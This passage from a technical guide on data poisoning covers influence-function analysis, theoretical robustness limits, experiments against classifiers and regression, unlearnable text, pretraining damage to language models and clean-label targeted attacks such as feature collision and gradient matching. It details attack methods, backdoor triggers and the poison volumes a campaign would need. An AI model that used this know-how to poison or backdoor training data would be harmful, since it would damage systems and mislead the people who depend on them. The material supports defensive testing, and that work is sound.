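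The ten poison points at 110 provide a simple check of the formula. Choosing the mean of class A amounts to minimising the average squared error, for which H is 2. At θ₀ = 0 the gradient g is 2 × (0 − 110) = −220, and the poison makes up 10 of class A's 110 points, so ε is 1/11. The formula gives a shift of (1/11) × ½ × 220 = 10, which is correct. The formula is exact here because squared error has the same curvature everywhere, but for most other losses it is an approximation.

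The same reasoning shows why general damage and damage to one chosen input grow at different speeds. Since θ₀ is at the bottom of the clean loss, the ground there is flat, and a small step in any direction barely raises the average. The first effect comes from the curvature:

change in average loss ≈ ½ ε² gᵀ H⁻¹ g

A single input is different, because the model is at the minimum of the average loss and usually not at the minimum for that input. Its own gradient, called t, is not zero, so the change is

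change in loss on the chosen input ≈ −ε tᵀ H⁻¹ g

The raised T means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added. Poisoning makes the model do worse on some inputs and better on others, and to first order these changes cancel out across the clean data. An attacker targeting one input does not need the model to do worse on the rest.

At ε = 0.001, the first-order term is in the thousandths and the second-order term is in the millionths. For example, adding one poisoned point at 1 to 999 clean points with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 moves the mean to 0.001. The average squared error on clean data rises from 1 to 1.000001, while the squared error on an input at −1 rises from 1 to about 1.002, an increase roughly 2,000 times as large.

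The ratio between the two increases in error also depends on how extreme the poisoned point is. If the point is at 110 instead, the mean moves to 0.11, the average error rises to 1.012 and the error on the chosen input rises to 1.23. The increase on the chosen input is still larger, but only by a factor of about 19. A more extreme point raises both errors more and is easier to see in the overall figures. This is one reason a subtle integrity attack can get through a test that would catch a crude one.

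Poison that raises the loss on an input changes the model's answer only if the input ends up on the other side of the decision boundary. Koh and Liang tested how often this was possible with a classifier that told dogs from fish. They used an existing image network and trained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of each animal. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591, they looked for a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, that would make the model misclassify the test image. They succeeded for 57% of the images. Changing two training images worked for 77%, and changing ten worked for all but one.

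One image in 1,800 is a poison rate of less than 0.06%. But the researchers knew the whole system and made a separate poisoned dataset for each target, so the 57% is not the share of test images that one attack would cause the model to misclassify. They also expected the attack to become harder with more training data. The pixel changes were tiny, but they shifted the network's internal features by about the usual distance between a training image and the centre of its class, so a defender could also look for poison in those features.

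### Where the formula strains

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of a smooth loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that there is too little poison to change the curvature much. Without the upward curvature, H has no usable inverse. The argument about average loss also assumes that the test data resemble the clean training data, since otherwise the model may not be at the minimum of the test loss.

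Logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, meets these conditions if the developer adds a penalty on large weights. Nearest-neighbour classification does not, because it has no weights for the poison to shift gradually. Each poisoned point determines the predictions in the small region around it, so the average damage grows roughly in proportion to ε.

Almost all of the assumptions hold poorly for large neural networks. These networks usually have more weights than the data can determine, so the loss is flat in many directions, and it may curve downwards in some. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The flat directions are usually handled by damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H so that it has an inverse. Damping also keeps the estimated weights artificially close to the current ones.

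Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with the results of removing an example and retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. The researchers traced the gap to five causes and found that three accounted for most of it:

- Retraining starts from new random weights and may end at a different minimum, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the old one.
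- Damping holds the weights back.
- Retraining a network that had not finished learning changes it for reasons that have nothing to do with the removed example.

The approximation errors, from treating curves as straight lines and solving the equations inexactly, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates instead predict fairly accurately how the existing network would respond to a small change that keeps most of its predictions in place. This may also explain why Koh and Liang found a good match, with a correlation of 0.86, on a small network that had not converged, since they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

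How poison nudges an already trained model may be the more relevant question for an attacker who poisons a fine-tuning stage, since fine-tuning starts from existing weights. It is less relevant to poison in pretraining, which is present while the model is first learning its weights.

Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on a full training set and on a copy with every sentence containing a certain grammatical feature or fact removed. They then checked whether three influence methods could pick out the sentences responsible. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the feature or fact.

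The prediction that general damage grows with ε² is also shaky for pretraining. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove that a smooth loss with upward curvature at its minimum can produce only whole-number powers of ε, and normally the square. In their own pretraining runs the power was not a whole number, so some assumption must have failed. (Their damage curves belong with the tests of general performance.)

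They suggest two reasons. First, if a model stops training early, or if the test text differs from the training text, the test loss is not flat at the model's weights, so a term proportional to ε remains. Second, if many directions are nearly flat, longer training lets the poison move the weights along more of them. Measurements on a model with 168 million weights supported the second idea, but the link to full-scale training remains a hypothesis. Developers can rely on the contrast between ε and ε² for small, well-behaved models. For a large network, the contrast is a reason to test chosen inputs separately, but it doesn't reliably predict how much average performance will drop.

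### A limit that no learner can beat

A developer might hope that a clever enough algorithm could tolerate any small amount of poison. The limit that Kearns and Li proved rules this out. It applies to Valiant's setting, where chance decides which examples the adversary can corrupt. If the developer wants a guarantee that the model's error will be below r, whatever the data look like, the poison rate must stay below

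r ÷ (1 + r)

For an error below 1%, the poison rate has to be under 0.99%. For an error below 10%, it has to be under 9.1%.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof that needs only two inputs, u and v. Input u makes up 99% of the data and v makes up the other 1%. The label of u is known, but the label of v could be 0 or 1. Whenever the adversary can corrupt an example, the learner sees v with the wrong label.

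Suppose the adversary corrupts 99 of 10,000 examples. About 99 of the 9,901 clean examples will contain v with its true label, and the 99 corrupted ones will contain it with the false label. The learner therefore receives v labelled 0 about half the time and 1 about half the time, whichever label is true. More data would not help, since both counts would grow together. Any label the learner assigns to v will be wrong for one of the two possible true labels, and its error in that case is 1%.

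The adversary only has to outnumber the clean examples of one rare case, v, rather than the whole clean dataset. Random label errors would seldom fall on v.

Diochnos distinguishes this setting from poisoning, where an attacker with a fixed budget can choose which examples to alter. That choice gives the attacker more freedom, so the limit still applies and real attackers may do more damage. Kearns and Li also showed that for some tasks, a learner that sees both positive and negative examples can tolerate more errors than any learner that sees only one kind.

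At a poison rate of ε, no algorithm that gives one fixed answer for each input can guarantee an error below about ε ÷ (1 − ε). According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), an algorithm that picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the training data achieves this limit. In the earlier example, this algorithm would choose the threshold between A and B that makes the fewest mistakes. It would accept errors on the ten points at 110 and leave the boundary where it was.

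Finding the model with the fewest mistakes is often too slow, so most practical algorithms minimise a smoother loss, such as squared error. With such a loss, one extreme example can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. This is how 5% poison can wreck a nearest-mean classifier even though the theoretical limit is only about 5% error.

A learner can do better by answering at random. If it tosses a coin each time it is given v, it is wrong half the time in both cases, so its error is 0.5% instead of 1%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* gives an algorithm whose error can be brought as close as desired to this halved limit, which earlier work had shown to be the lowest possible.

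The limit gets much worse if the attacker knows which input the model will face. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can replace a share ε of the training set after seeing the test input. If some model in the class is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is of the order of

d × ε

where d is the VC dimension. This measures the flexibility of a class of models, as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries drawn through 99 measurements, d is 100. At ε = 0.001 the unavoidable error is then of the order of 10%, compared with about 0.1% for an attacker with no particular input in mind. As in the dog and fish experiment, the 10% counts inputs that the attacker could get wrong one at a time, each with its own poison.

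If no model in the class is perfect, the attacker can do even more damage. Hanneke and colleagues found that in some cases an attacker can force any learner that makes no random choices to make at least twice as many errors as the best model. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) showed that random choices help, reducing the extra error to the order of √(dε), or about 32% for the same figures. These results leave out constant factors, so they show how the risk grows but not its actual size. For a large neural network, d is so high that the formulas allow an error of 100%, which makes them uninformative.

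### Data that resist poisoning

The limits above hold for the worst possible data, and attacks on a developer's own data may do much less damage. Suya and colleagues investigated this by running four leading attacks on linear classifiers, which draw a straight boundary between two classes. They used seven datasets and added three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, with no defence in place. On most datasets the four attacks did about equally well, but their success varied enormously between datasets.

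The table gives the results for a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and "1–7" is the task of telling ones from sevens. Adult is census data, Dogfish contains images of dogs and fish, and Enron contains spam and legitimate email.

| Dataset | Error on clean data | Increase after poisoning (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
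|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns explain most of the pattern. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured along the direction the clean classifier uses to tell them apart. One column divides it by the spread within each class, which shows how cleanly the classes separate. The other divides it by the permitted range, which shows how extreme a poisoned example can be compared with the gap between the classes. Both ratios are high for the resistant datasets and very low for the spam data.

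The two-learner example shows why. The ten poisoned points did nothing when the classes were at 0 and 1,000, because the classes were so far apart, and they did little when inputs were limited to 15, because the permitted range was so small. Suya and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers, the error after the best possible attack is at most the clean model's loss, which is lower when the classes are well separated, plus ε times a penalty that grows with the permitted range.

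The best attack is known exactly for a simple case in which each input is a single measurement and each of the two classes follows a bell curve. With enough poison and a wide enough range of values to choose from, the attacker can make the classifier swap the two labels. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the boundary between the classes, which does less harm when few inputs lie near it.

Accuracy on clean data is a poor predictor of how much damage poisoning does. Filtered Enron is the Enron email data without the 3% of messages closest to the decision boundary. The clean model makes almost no errors on it, yet poisoning raises the error rate by 33 percentage points. On Adult, the clean model's error rate is above 20%, and poisoning adds only about 3 points. Spammers have a motive to poison spam filters, and a filter with excellent test results could still be one of the easiest models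 to damage.

The researchers acknowledge that their findings are correlations across seven datasets, although changing one factor at a time in MNIST 1–7 also changed the damage gradually. Narrowing the permitted range helped the email classifier only a little. A filter that removed outlying points reduced the poisoned error from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filter raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 but left the first at 1.18, which suggests that the overlap between the classes was still a problem.

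### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a rule that would cover any learner and any task. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a certain input correctly. The conjecture is that if the training set has N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

N ÷ n

poisoned ones for that input. If a million examples are available and the task needs 1,000, the lethal dose is of the order of 1,000 examples. If the task needs 10,000, it is of the order of 100. The attacker may add and remove examples and knows what clean data look like.

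Intuitively, a learner needs about n examples to learn the task. If N ÷ n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one on average, so samples large enough to learn from are no longer reliably clean.

The amount of poisoned data needed for an attack differs from input to input. A handwritten 1 is easy to recognise and takes few examples to learn, so it should be harder to attack than an 8, which looks more like other digits.

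Wang and colleagues prove the rule in several cases. In the easiest one, the inputs fall into k perfectly separate groups, and the learner only has to find out which label goes with which group, which takes about k examples. Each group has about N ÷ k examples in the training set, so an attacker who can alter roughly that many can hide the label of any one group. In the hardest case, the m inputs have nothing in common, and the learner must memorise the label of each. This takes about m examples, and the attacker needs to alter about N ÷ m. They also prove the rule for classes with bell-shaped distributions.

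Their more general argument uses the same idea as the proof of the Kearns and Li limit. Suppose two possible worlds have different right answers, but their data differ by only a small share δ. A learner needs at least about 1 ÷ δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing a share δ of the training set. Tasks that need a lot of data are therefore easy to poison.

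An older result supports the same conclusion. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a method from Kearns and Li for making an efficient learner tolerate poisoned data. If the learner needs s clean examples, the method tolerates a poison rate of about log(s) ÷ s. At this rate, about one in every s random samples of size s contains no poison, so a learner that tries enough samples will eventually train on a clean one.

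Nobody appears to have published a general proof or refutation of the conjecture. The argument about two worlds does not prove it, because 1 ÷ δ is only the minimum number of examples needed, and noisy labels can make the real number much larger. Take a task with a single input, where 51% of the clean examples have the right label and 49% the wrong one. A majority vote needs about 4,000 examples to be right nine times out of ten. Under the conjecture, the lethal dose for a million examples would therefore be around 250. But the right label leads by about 20,000, so an attacker would have to switch about 10,000 labels to overturn the majority. The ratio between these two numbers keeps growing as the split approaches 50:50, so no fixed constant can correct the estimate. The conjecture looks more likely to hold for tasks in which each input has one clear answer.

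The rule is also hard to use for calculations. Suya and colleagues note that n is usually unknown, and that the rule may be too pessimistic about attackers who can add examples but not remove any, which describes most outsiders. The dose is also the most that the best possible defence could withstand. An ordinary learner may fail at a far smaller dose, as the nearest-mean classifier does when a single poisoned point is far enough away.

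The conjecture suggests that reducing the amount of data a learner needs is a practical way to make it more robust. Some certified defences already depend on this, because they train many models on separate parts of the dataset and combine their predictions by voting. If each model needs less data, the dataset can be split among more models, and an attacker has to corrupt more of them.

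## Testing for a general loss of performance

A developer who suspects that a data source is harming a model can train two models, one with the source and one without, and compare them. The difference may be small and is easy to measure badly.

### Matched runs

The two models need the same design, the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule, so that they differ only in their data. Halder and colleagues set up their pretraining experiments this way. For each poison rate they trained a poisoned model and a clean one, tested both on the same clean text at the same points in training, and calculated

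Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so Δ = 0.02 means that the poisoned model is 2% worse.

If a developer removes a suspect source to train a clean model for comparison, the clean model trains on less text and may do worse for that reason alone. Replacing the source with an equal amount of similar, trusted text keeps the comparison fair. If the model trained on the suspect source then does worse than the clean one, the source may be poisoned or just poor in quality, and either is a reason to drop it.

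Chance also affects the result. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data with different seeds get different scores. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on clean and on altered programming problems, using three seeds for each. The average score on 32 test problems fell from 80.2% to 72.9%, a difference of fewer than three problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points in both groups. A gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten even if the altered data had done no harm.

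To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one standard deviation, a developer needs about 17 training runs with the source and 17 without. Detecting a drop twice as large takes about six of each. Using the same seed for both models removes some of the noise, but the runs still diverge once they see different data. Hardly anyone can afford 17 full pretraining runs, so most developers would have to test smaller models and hope the result carries over to larger ones.

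The test data must come from somewhere the attacker could not reach, because a poisoned validation set can make the damaged model look better. Suppose 1% of the validation text is random characters. The clean model has an average loss of 3.00 per token on ordinary text and 9.00 on the random characters, or 3.06 overall. The poisoned model has a higher loss on ordinary text, 3.02, but it was trained on random characters, so its loss on them is only 5.50. Its overall loss is about 3.04, so it appears to be the better model even though its perplexity on ordinary text is 2% higher. Halder and colleagues tested every poisoned model on both clean and poisoned text, but used only the clean results to measure damage.

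Averages can also hide damage in one part of the data. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), an attack with less than 4% poison raised a classifier's error on the handwritten digit 8 from about 20% to 50%, with little effect on other digits. If all ten digits are equally common, that adds only about three percentage points to the overall error. Developers should compare the two models on each class, language or subject as well as overall.

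### The SpamBayes experiment

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that a small number of emails could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on everyone's mail and correctly labelled all the attacker's messages as spam. They also assumed that the attacker could write the text of messages but not their headers.

Each attack message contained a whole dictionary, so after retraining, the filter counted most ordinary words as stronger evidence of spam. In a test on a public collection of real email, with about 10,000 messages in the training set, 101 attack messages (1%) made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. A list of 90,000 common words from online discussion groups worked better than a dictionary of 98,568 words because it included slang and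 frequent misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original mail, or at least 86% of the total text. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word, which is why the number of messages mattered so much. A language model learns from every token, so the share of text would be a better measure for it.

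Nelson and colleagues also ran a small version of the matched test on single emails. They trained filters with and without each suspect message and counted the mistakes on 50 other emails. On average, each dictionary message caused at least 6.8 more legitimate emails to be misclassified, while ordinary spam messages caused at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two kinds of message perfectly. Each filter had only 20 training messages, which made the effect of adding one more large enough to see.

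The same test failed against a targeted attack, in which the attacker guessed words from one future email and sent spam containing them. The test emails did not resemble the targeted email, so the test did not detect the damage.

### Support vector machines and regression

Unlike the dictionary attack, which needed no knowledge of the training data, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumed an attacker with full knowledge and used a program to search for the most harmful example. The program copied a training image, gave it the wrong label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's error on separate validation images. It recalculated the classifier after each step.

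The researchers tested this on three pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. One poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than a wrong label alone did. The altered images had begun to look like the digit on their false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

This result was the best of five attempts, though it is often quoted as proof that one bad example can wreck a classifier. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explains that without picking the best attempt, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to do the same damage. Results also varied a lot between runs because the training and validation sets were small.

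Poisoning can do more damage to regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked four kinds of linear regression using data on health, loans and property. The attacker could choose both the inputs and the answer of each poisoned example, as long as they stayed within the normal range. The attacks raised the average squared error to as much as 155.7 times that of a clean model, which, after taking the square root, means a typical error about 12 times as large.

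One of the models predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous at the wrong dose. The poison changed the predicted dose for three quarters of patients, by 93% on average. For a tenth of those patients, the change was 359%. A follow-up paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), found that 2% poison was enough to reduce the number of patients who would have received an acceptable dose.

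### Why small amounts rarely ruin a deep network

Deep networks have lost less accuracy in these tests. One of the strongest attacks of 2022 lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by only 5.5 percentage points with three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) investigated whether the attacks were weak or the networks were hard to damage, and found evidence of both.

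Their analysis starts with the bad model that the attacker wants, with weights w, and works out whether training could end there. Training can settle only where the pulls of all the examples cancel out:

clean gradient + r × poison gradient = 0

Here r is the number of poisoned examples per clean one, and each gradient is an average calculated at w. A bad model gets many clean examples wrong, so the clean data pull the weights strongly away from w. The poison has to pull just as strongly in the opposite direction.

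In logistic regression, there is a limit to how strongly it can do so. An example supports the bad model only if its label agrees with that model's prediction. But if the two agree, the example's loss is already low, so it has little effect on the weights. Measured along the direction of w, no example can contribute more than about 0.28. The attacker therefore needs

r ≥ (clean pull along w) ÷ 0.28

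If the clean pull is 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones to produce that model, whatever poison they choose.

Linear regression with squared error has no such limit if the attacker can use any values, because a training example has more influence on the model the further its target value is from the prediction. In principle, the attacker can then produce any model by poisoning any share of the data above zero.

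For neural networks, Lu and colleagues proved that passing a similar threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. They then built a stronger attack that searches for poisoned data whose gradient cancels the gradient of the clean data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this attack removed.

| Model and images | Clean accuracy | 3 poisoned per 100 clean | 10 per 100 | 100 per 100 |
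|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 92.4% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 99.1% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

Even with as much poison as clean data, the networks kept most of their accuracy, partly because of the targets Lu and colleagues chose. The target version of ResNet-18 was only 21.7 points less accurate than the clean one, so the attack could hardly do more damage. The estimated thresholds for the four targets ranged from about 1 to 1.3 poisoned examples per clean one. Those estimates use the two-class formula, which matched the results better. The limit they proved for tasks with more classes is at least four times lower.

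An attacker below the threshold cannot produce one particular bad model but can still do harm. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 81% would make many image classifiers unfit for use, and the metagradient attack described earlier did similar damage with 2.5% poison. Both attacks relied on detailed knowledge of the system. The poisoned images in the table could also contain pixel values outside the normal range. Keeping the values within the range of the clean digits reduced the damage to the small convolutional network at 3 per 100 from 9.6 points to 5.9. An outsider posting material without access to the training data would probably achieve less.

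### Data made unlearnable by its owner

Owners who want their data to be useless for training can poison all of it before they publish it. Researchers call the result unlearnable data and first developed it for images.

The original method makes very small changes to each image that lower a model's training loss. These changes add a pattern that makes the label easy to predict, so the model learns the pattern instead of what the picture shows. It then fails on ordinary pictures, which do not contain the pattern.

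Lu and colleagues treat this as the extreme case in which the attacker controls the whole training set. The protection tends to weaken quickly when the trainer also has clean images, because the shortcut doesn't work on them and the model has to learn real features to fit them. A method designed for altering whole datasets lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 6.0 points with three poisoned images per 100 clean ones, and by 9.8 points with equal numbers of each. If a company collected photographs from millions of people and a few of them protected their own, its model would therefore lose little accuracy.

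Trainers can also use adversarial training, in which the model is trained on inputs altered to mislead it and so relies less on faint patterns. Researchers have responded with changes to the training data that are designed to work despite adversarial training.

Text is harder to protect than images because it has no pixels to adjust slightly, and changing words can change the meaning. Earlier methods inserted words that a classifier would associate with a label, but most language-model training has no fixed set of labels. TextCloak instead trains one language model to rewrite questions while leaving the answers unchanged. During training, it fine-tunes a second model on each set of rewritten questions and tests it on clean ones. It rewards rewrites that make the second model perform worse on the clean questions, and penalises those that change the meaning or read unnaturally.

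Zhao and colleagues tested the rewritten text on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. The table shows its average scores without fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on the original text, and after fine-tuning on the protected text.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Original text | Protected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
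| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |

On the science and medical questions, the model did much worse after fine-tuning on protected text than it did without fine-tuning. On MATH, the protection largely failed, because the model still gained more than three quarters of what it would have gained from the original text. Only the HumanEval result could easily be due to chance.

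The protection also worked when only a fifth of the training text was protected and the rest was clean questions from a similar source. Training on this mixture reduced the ARC-Challenge score from 91.2% to 40.8% and the MedQA score from 62.7% to 32.0%. Unlearnable images keep a model from learning something new, which clean images can still teach it. The protected text seems to damage abilities the model already had, which would explain why adding clean data helped so little.

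Part of the damage may be to the format of the answers rather than the model's knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the capable models GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 scored 21.6% and 18.6% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would score about 25%. This suggests the scoring marked down correct answers in an unexpected form. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question also cut Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 12.3%, slightly more than TextCloak did.

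Zhao and colleagues tried several countermeasures, including adversarial training, paraphrasing, lower-casing the text and removing punctuation. Adversarial training helped most and removing punctuation least, but none restored normal performance. TextCloak had less effect when the trainer updated all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added weights. A trainer could compare the fine-tuned model with the original and discard data that made it worse, which is what the data's owner wanted. The experiments used fine-tuning sets of at most 1,200 examples, so they do not show whether protected pages would harm pretraining.

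### Damage to language models in pretraining

Halder and colleagues measured general damage in pretraining with models of 135 million to 1.29 billion weights, trained on about 9 billion to 40 billion tokens. Their poison consisted of short chats in which a trigger preceded random characters or a passage of French. This is a common design for a backdoor, but they measured how well the models predicted clean English. They found that the damage approximately followed a power law:

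Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

As before, ε is the poison rate. C sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage grows as ε increases. Doubling the poison rate doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

The earlier derivation for smooth losses gives an exponent of 2, but the fitted exponents were not whole numbers.

Halder and colleagues explain this with heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but not negligible. Those values hold some of the useful information. A learner that cuts them off lets in less poison but loses this information.

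Let τ be the cut-off. The error from lost information shrinks as τ to the power −β, and the error from poison grows as ε times τ to the power γ, where β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data. The best cut-off roughly balances the two errors. Each is then proportional to ε to the power β ÷ (β + γ). The loss grows with the square of the error, so

a = 2β ÷ (β + γ)

For example, if β is 1 and γ is 0.5, a is about 1.33. If extreme values become rare very quickly, β is large and the exponent returns to 2.

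Developers don't set such a cut-off in pretraining, but Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training acts as one. Stopping early leaves the flattest directions of the loss unlearned, which limits both what the model can learn from the clean data and what the poison can change. They assume that training stops near the point where these two effects balance, but nothing in ordinary training guarantees this.

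The exponent also depends on the amount of clean data. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, one choice of heavy-tailed data gave an exponent of 1 with plenty of clean data per weight and 0.5 with little. Reducing the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second, because a single poisoned example can dominate the weight it affects when data are scarce.

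At the planned end of training, both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C increases the damage at every poison rate, but a higher a makes the damage fall faster as the rate drops. A large model could therefore lose more performance than a small one at 10% poison and less at 0.1%. Both values also changed as training continued. According to the theory, the exponent a starts near 1, then falls towards zero in small models and rises above 1 in larger ones. A test on a small model could therefore give the wrong result for the full-sized one.

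### How much poison a campaign would need

The power law gives a rough idea of what a campaign to make language models worse would have to achieve. Suppose that poisoning 10% of the training data raises a model's perplexity by 5%. The table shows what it would then take to raise perplexity by 1% for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, if each poisoned page contains 1,000 tokens.

| Exponent a | Poison rate needed | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned pages |
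|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 40 billion | 40 million |
| 1 | 2% | 200 billion | 200 million |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 340 billion | 340 million |
| 2 | 4.5% | 450 billion | 450 million |

These pages would also have to survive filtering, as about 7% of sampled pages with comments did in the open pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested. At that rate, an attacker would have to publish more than half a billion pages for even 40 million to survive. By comparison, planting a backdoor took 250 documents in the experiment mentioned earlier.

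The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If 10% poison made perplexity 50% worse, the number of pages would fall from 200 million to 20 million with an exponent of 1, and from 40 million to 400,000 with an exponent of 0.5. Halder and colleagues expect exponents of about 1 or more in larger models, which favours the higher figures, but they warn that the law may not hold at very low poison rates. Their poison also began with a trigger, which may have helped the models keep it separate from ordinary text, so poison without a trigger could do more damage.

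On these figures, a protest such as Poison Fountain is unlikely to make a large general-purpose model noticeably worse overall. It is more likely to do so in an area with little training data. If a model's training set contains only 100 million tokens of a rare programming language, 2% of that is 2 million tokens, or about 2,000 pages of faulty code. The damage might barely show in the overall perplexity. Training on code with subtle logic errors may not raise perplexity even on that language, because such code looks much like correct code. The developer would therefore also need to run the programs each model writes.

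## Testing for chosen errors and hidden triggers

After an integrity attack, a model may score as well as before on every standard benchmark, because benchmarks seldom contain the inputs the attacker chose. An attack that changes the answers to some share of the test questions can lower the score by at most that share. Misclassifying one more picture in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all, since the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

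Benchmark scores are also too imprecise to show changes this small. A model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a drop of one point could easily be chance. A longer benchmark would reduce that error but would still miss the attack if none of its questions covered the attacker's subject. Testers therefore have to look for particular kinds of wrong behaviour, which is easier if they know something about how attackers produce them.

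### Changing one answer with correctly labelled pictures

The most direct targeted attack adds the target itself to the training set with the wrong label, but anyone who checks the labels can spot the error. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, got the same result with pictures whose labels looked correct.

Their method is called feature collision. An image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer chooses a label from them. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have almost the same features. If the target is a photograph of a fish, the attacker takes a base picture of a dog and searches for a poisoned picture p that minimises

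‖f(p) − f(target)‖² + β‖p − base‖²

Here f gives a picture's features. The left-hand term is small when the poison has nearly the same features as the fish, and the right-hand term is small when the poison still looks like the original dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. A human checker sees a dog and labels the poison "dog". Training then moves the boundary between the classes until the poison is on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too because its features are similar to the poison's.

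Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog and fish task from Koh and Liang's experiment, again retraining only the last layer of an existing network. They targeted each of 1,099 test pictures in turn, using one poisoned picture each time, and succeeded every time. On average, the boundary turned by 23 degrees, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

This task was unusually easy to attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poison. The attacker also knew the network's weights, which is realistic if the developer builds on a public model.

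The attack was much harder when training could change every layer. The early layers adjusted until the poisoned frog had the features of an ordinary frog again, so the target airplane stayed grouped with the other airplanes. To overcome this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each of about 50 poisoned pictures. This succeeded up to 60% of the time, though they started from a small network that had already learned the task.

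### Poisoning a network trained from scratch

A network trained from scratch has no fixed features for the poison to match, so Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) matched gradients instead in *Witches' Brew*.

Suppose the mislabelled target were in the training set. Whenever training reached it, the algorithm would compute a gradient t and move the weights to make the wrong label more likely. In gradient matching, the attacker slightly alters some correctly labelled pictures so that their combined gradient g points in nearly the same direction as t. A training step of size α on these pictures moves the weights by −αg, which changes the loss for the target with the attacker's label by about

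−α (t · g)

The dot stands for the same sum of products as in the influence-function formulas. The sum is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, so each training step on the poison makes the wrong label more likely, even though the target is not in the training set.

The attacker matches the gradients on one clean network that has finished training, but the victim's weights change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues found that the match still carried over well enough. When a network trained on the poisoned data, its gradients kept pointing partly in the attacker's direction, whereas the gradients of a network training on clean data soon turned the other way.

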